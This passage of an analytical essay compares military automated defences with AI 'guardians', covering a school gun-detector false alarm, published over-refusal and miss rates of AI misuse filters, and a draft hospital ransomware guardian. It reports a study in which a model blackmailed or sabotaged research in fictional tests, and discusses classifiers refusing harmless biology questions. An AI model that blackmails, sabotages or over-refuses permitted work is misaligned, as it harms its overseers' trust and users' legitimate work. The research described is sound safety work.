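Omnilert's spokesperson said lighting and other image problems had made the crisp packet look like a gun. The inspector general found instead that the software had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. Both may be partly right if the camera caught him putting the packet away.

School officials said at the time that the system was working as intended. That is true in the sense that the object matched the profile, as a friendly Harrier did when a Phalanx aimed at it. But this is little reassurance to students, because a student's hand could match the profile again.

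The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", because it does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. The inspector general's reason is weak, because software that does not consider race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if cameras capture dark skin less clearly in the evening. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would test for this, but the reported findings include no such comparison. Davis also questioned whether the principal would have reported white students, which no test of the software could answer.

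#### The response

The school system retrained administrators and police in November. Investigators could not confirm that staff had attended training before the system went live, because nobody could produce attendance records. They recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

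County councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad outcomes involve "multiple failure points". The recommendations address several of these but still rely on a busy principal noticing a message. A safer design would send each alert to the reviewers first and to everyone else only if the reviewers confirmed it. In a real shooting, that could delay the response by a minute or two, and people might die as a result. The school could reduce this risk by letting the first alert lock outside doors at once, while requiring confirmation before anyone called armed police.

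### Published error rates for misuse filters

AI companies publish more about their filters' mistakes than armies publish about their weapons' mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a test of a new filter on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The test was a "shadow deployment", in which the filter assessed requests but could not block them, much as an army could run sentry guns in a mode that can't fire.

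The filter checked requests in two stages. The first check used little compute and sent about 5.5 percent of requests to a more careful second check. The whole system would have refused 0.05 percent of all requests, so the second check cleared about 99 of every 100 that the first had flagged. This shows the benefit of checking again before acting, which took far less time here than it does at a border.

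The 0.05 percent figure is an upper limit on false alarms, as a share of all traffic, because some of the refused requests may have been dangerous. It does not measure how many dangerous requests got through. A month of traffic shows only which requests the filter flagged, so estimating missed threats requires testing the filter on requests that people already know to be dangerous.

At launch, the classifiers on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent, since a session can contain many requests and the newer classifiers covered many more subjects. Anthropic had also deliberately made them so broad that they sent almost every biology question to the weaker model. It accepted many false alarms for a while because it judged that a catastrophe would be far worse than annoyed users.

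Anthropic blocks some harmless requests because they are close to dangerous ones, and it calls these requests a "safety margin". In August 2026 it narrowed this margin. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe in detail which benign uses are allowed, asked outside experts to comment and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Anthropic said the classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests, but it didn't publish a rate of missed threats with these results, so outsiders can't judge the change as a whole.

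Professional researchers in fields such as virology and toxicology still could not use the full model for that work, so Anthropic gives verified scientists separate access with fewer restrictions. This is a form of identification friend or foe, and it has the same weakness, because it does not distinguish an unregistered scientist from an impostor.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives both kinds of error for an OpenAI model. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the model with a set of questions called BioTIER. The model answered 99 percent of safe questions and refused 66 percent of high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90 percent.

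Dangerous questions, like border intruders, are rare. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million questions, a model with these rates would refuse 66 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one refusal in 150 would be correct. The true share of correct refusals may be higher, because the harmless questions in a test of safety filters are probably harder to classify than everyday ones.

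SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that most wrong refusals by the more cautious models involved questions close to dangerous topics. SecureBio concludes that defining the line between dangerous and harmless knowledge better would probably help. This is encouraging, since rewriting a definition is easier than building a better sensor.

Companies currently draw this line in very different places. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Its prompts came in groups of three that asked for similar things at different levels of risk. The grouping matters because a single refusal rate can't show whether a model refuses only dangerous requests or anything that mentions a virus.

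The filters can also delay a model's release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with very broad classifiers because improving them first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In November 2026, however, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

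### Fixed rules and explained purposes

A guardian with a wide remit will meet situations that no rule covers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for Anthropic's general-access models. The constitution is a long statement of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training.

Askell and colleagues mostly prefer judgement to rules, with the reasons explained, but keep a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious dangers. In their account, people can predict what a rule will do and check whether the model broke it, and it is harder to talk a model out of a rule than out of a judgement. But a rule can do harm in cases its writers did not foresee. Judgement adapts better to such cases, though it is harder to predict and test.

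Claude's constitution says rules make most sense where mistakes would do severe harm, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people would exploit flexibility. A guardian that can cut off hospital equipment or summon armed police meets all three conditions, so by that reasoning it should probably have more fixed rules than Claude does. Anthropic seems to follow this division in practice, since the constitution for its biology classifier is a collection of rules about what to allow and what to block.

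Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied whether teaching a model reasons for good behavior makes it behave better. They put versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, into fictional situations where it could reach a goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. The model did so 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

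A much larger set of these examples brought it down to about 1 percent. But training on conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on those conversations also behaved best on a separate, broader assessment. Training on cases like the test improved test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

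One likely reason is that a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. A thousand pictures of people holding guns could teach a camera system to recognise guns, or hands held at a certain angle. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that two language models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which written specification they had been trained on beforehand.

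This research applies only partly to guardians. Kutasov and colleagues measured whether a model itself behaves well, not whether it can recognise danger in others. A simple gun detector can't use an explanation, so the results are more relevant to a guardian built on a general language model, which could misuse its powers as well as misjudge a threat. Even there, the evidence is limited because the situations were fictional, the models were old, and the researchers were studying their own company's product.

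The finding about tests probably applies more widely. Someone who trains a guardian on last year's false alarms and tests it on similar ones will get a good score but learn little about how it will handle next year's. The Aegis trials had much the same problem because the crews knew an attack was coming.

A threat definition could combine the two approaches, using fixed rules to limit what the guardian may do and explained purposes to help it judge the evidence. The guardian's judgement could lead it to do less than the rules allow, or to ask a person, but never to do more. But it should not be able to completely ignore a strong warning sign based only on its own reasoning, because an attacker might supply the reasons.

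### A guardian for a hospital network

Suppose a hospital wants an AI guardian that can disconnect computers to stop ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. The guardian has to act quickly, but disconnecting the wrong machine could hurt a patient. The numbers in this draft are invented, and a real hospital would need to set its own.

| Part | Draft rule | Documented failure behind it |
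|---|---|---|
| Protected things | Patients' treatment first, then their records, then the computers | El Paso's gun had no data on the ship behind its target |
| Signs | Two signs from separate sources, such as bulk changes to files and unusual connections to other machines | Interference created a false track on one Patriot radar, and the battery fired |
| Exclusions | Scheduled backups and updates, confirmed with the system that runs them | The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes loaded |
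| Graded responses | Record, alert, restrict connections, disconnect | At Kenwood, one possible gun on a camera led to an armed police response |
| Time limits | A disconnection lasts 30 minutes unless the signs continue or a person renews it, and the guardian may disconnect at most 20 machines in 10 minutes | McAfee's faulty update disabled computers in many organisations at once |
| Human veto | A named person on duty can cancel any action, and cancelling reverses it everywhere | The Kenwood principal missed a cancellation, and nobody was at Cheng Kung's control panel |
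| End condition | Both signs have stopped and a technician has checked the machine | El Paso's gun fired again at a drone it had already hit |
| Expiry date | Six months for the whole definition, one week for any temporary increase in sensitivity | Early tank defences ignored slow objects, and armies later attacked tanks with slow drones |
| Log | Every match, including those that led to no action | The Gettysburg's strike group did little about identification faults that had lasted for weeks |

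#### Different machines need different rules

Suppose wrongly disconnecting an office computer for half an hour does 1 unit of harm, while leaving an infected one connected does 500. The guardian should disconnect the computer if the chance of infection is above about 0.2 percent. If the computer instead displays patients' heart rhythms to nurses, a wrong disconnection might also do 500 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent.

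An infection that starts on one machine and doubles every two minutes reaches 32 machines in ten minutes and 1,024 in twenty. Waiting ten minutes for approval would let it spread to 32 times as many machines, so the guardian should disconnect office computers by itself and let the person on duty reverse the decision.

For machines that patients depend on, the guardian should need consent from someone on the ward. A technician in another building can see that a computer is behaving strangely but may not know that a surgeon is using it. While the guardian waits, it can block every connection the machine doesn't need for treatment. This gives the infection fewer ways to spread and keeps the display working.

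The hospital also has to decide what the guardian should do if it loses contact with the person on duty. Hamas's attack on the Gaza border guns showed the danger of a guard that can do nothing without a connection. For office computers, the guardian could continue as before, since a mistake is easy to repair. For treatment machines, it should sound a local alarm and leave the machines connected.

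#### Why limit the number of machines

If the guardian assesses each of a hospital's 5,000 machines once an hour, it makes 120,000 assessments a day. If one in 100,000 is wrong, it will disconnect a harmless machine about once a day, which the staff can handle. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it will make 120 mistakes a day, and people will start to ignore it, as the guards at Y-12 did with their alarms.

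At the lower rate, 20 separate false alarms in ten minutes would almost never happen by chance. If the guardian reaches that limit, either a real infection is spreading or a rule is matching something normal on every machine. Both need a person's immediate attention, and the guardian would have trouble telling which is happening because its own rule may be the problem.

Because of the limit, a real infection could keep spreading while people investigated. After reaching the limit, the guardian could still block traffic between departments, which would slow an infection while leaving the machines within each ward connected to one another. This would interrupt some services, such as sending scans from radiology, so the hospital would need to rehearse working without them.

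#### Exclusions, testing and records

Backup software, like a friendly aircraft, can be mistaken for a threat. It can resemble ransomware because it reads and encrypts large numbers of files, often at night. But an attacker might take over the backup system, so when a backup is confirmed, the guardian should reduce its response to the alert rather than ignore it. Without confirmation, the guardian should treat the activity as unknown, not hostile.

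Before giving the guardian any power to act, the hospital should run it in shadow mode for several months, including a holiday period and at least one major software update. In 90 days it would make almost 11 million assessments, but these would be far from independent because the same machines do much the same things every day. Staff should then practise planned disconnections during the day to find out what stops working.

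New versions should go to a few office computers first. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide. The damage had the same cause as in the McAfee case, an error that arrived almost everywhere at once, although the CrowdStrike update did not misidentify a threat.

A full log creates its own problems because it also records what staff and patients do. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and records any human access to that traffic. A hospital could similarly keep detailed records briefly and simple counts of alerts and mistakes for much longer.

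### The case against the analogy

Weapons built to stop missiles are probably a poor guide to judging people. Trophy's success is evidence that a machine can predict an impact in a fraction of a second, but not that anyone can write a good rule for deciding whether a student, an employee or a customer is dangerous.

There is little military evidence on how well machines judge people. Sentry guns are the closest comparison, and there is hardly any public record of them firing on their own. Almost all the experience from decades of automated defence comes from machines that did not have to judge people, so it offers little support for an AI guardian that would.

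Opponents also adapt much faster to software. Developing a new missile takes years, and an attacker has few chances to test it against a defended ship. Someone trying to misuse an AI model can rephrase a request and try again, so a threat definition that lasted 20 years at sea might last only weeks here. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every method of evading its filters, and aims to make evasion slow and difficult enough for the company to notice first.

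Investigators may also find it harder to learn from mistakes, because they can't know which part of the definition to correct until they establish what triggered an alert. The three published tests for Phalanx are simple enough that outsiders can estimate when the Learjet met them. A modern image classifier learns its profile from examples and has no such short list of conditions. After weeks of investigation, the inspector general and Omnilert's spokesperson still disagreed about whether the software had responded to a hand or a bag.

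Constant surveillance is a harm in itself, even when no alarm sounds. A ship's radar invades no one's privacy by tracking a missile, but a school camera system examines thousands of children every day who have done nothing to justify it. The error rates do not measure this intrusion, and a more accurate detector would not remove it.

The objections apply more strongly to using the military record as reassurance than to using its accidents as warnings, because many of those accidents involved ordinary communication failures that don't depend on what the sensor was looking for. The Gettysburg's crew missed calls to cease fire, and Kenwood's principal missed a text message. A school can learn from the Gettysburg that a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alarm, even if judging a radar track is a different problem from judging a teenager's hand.
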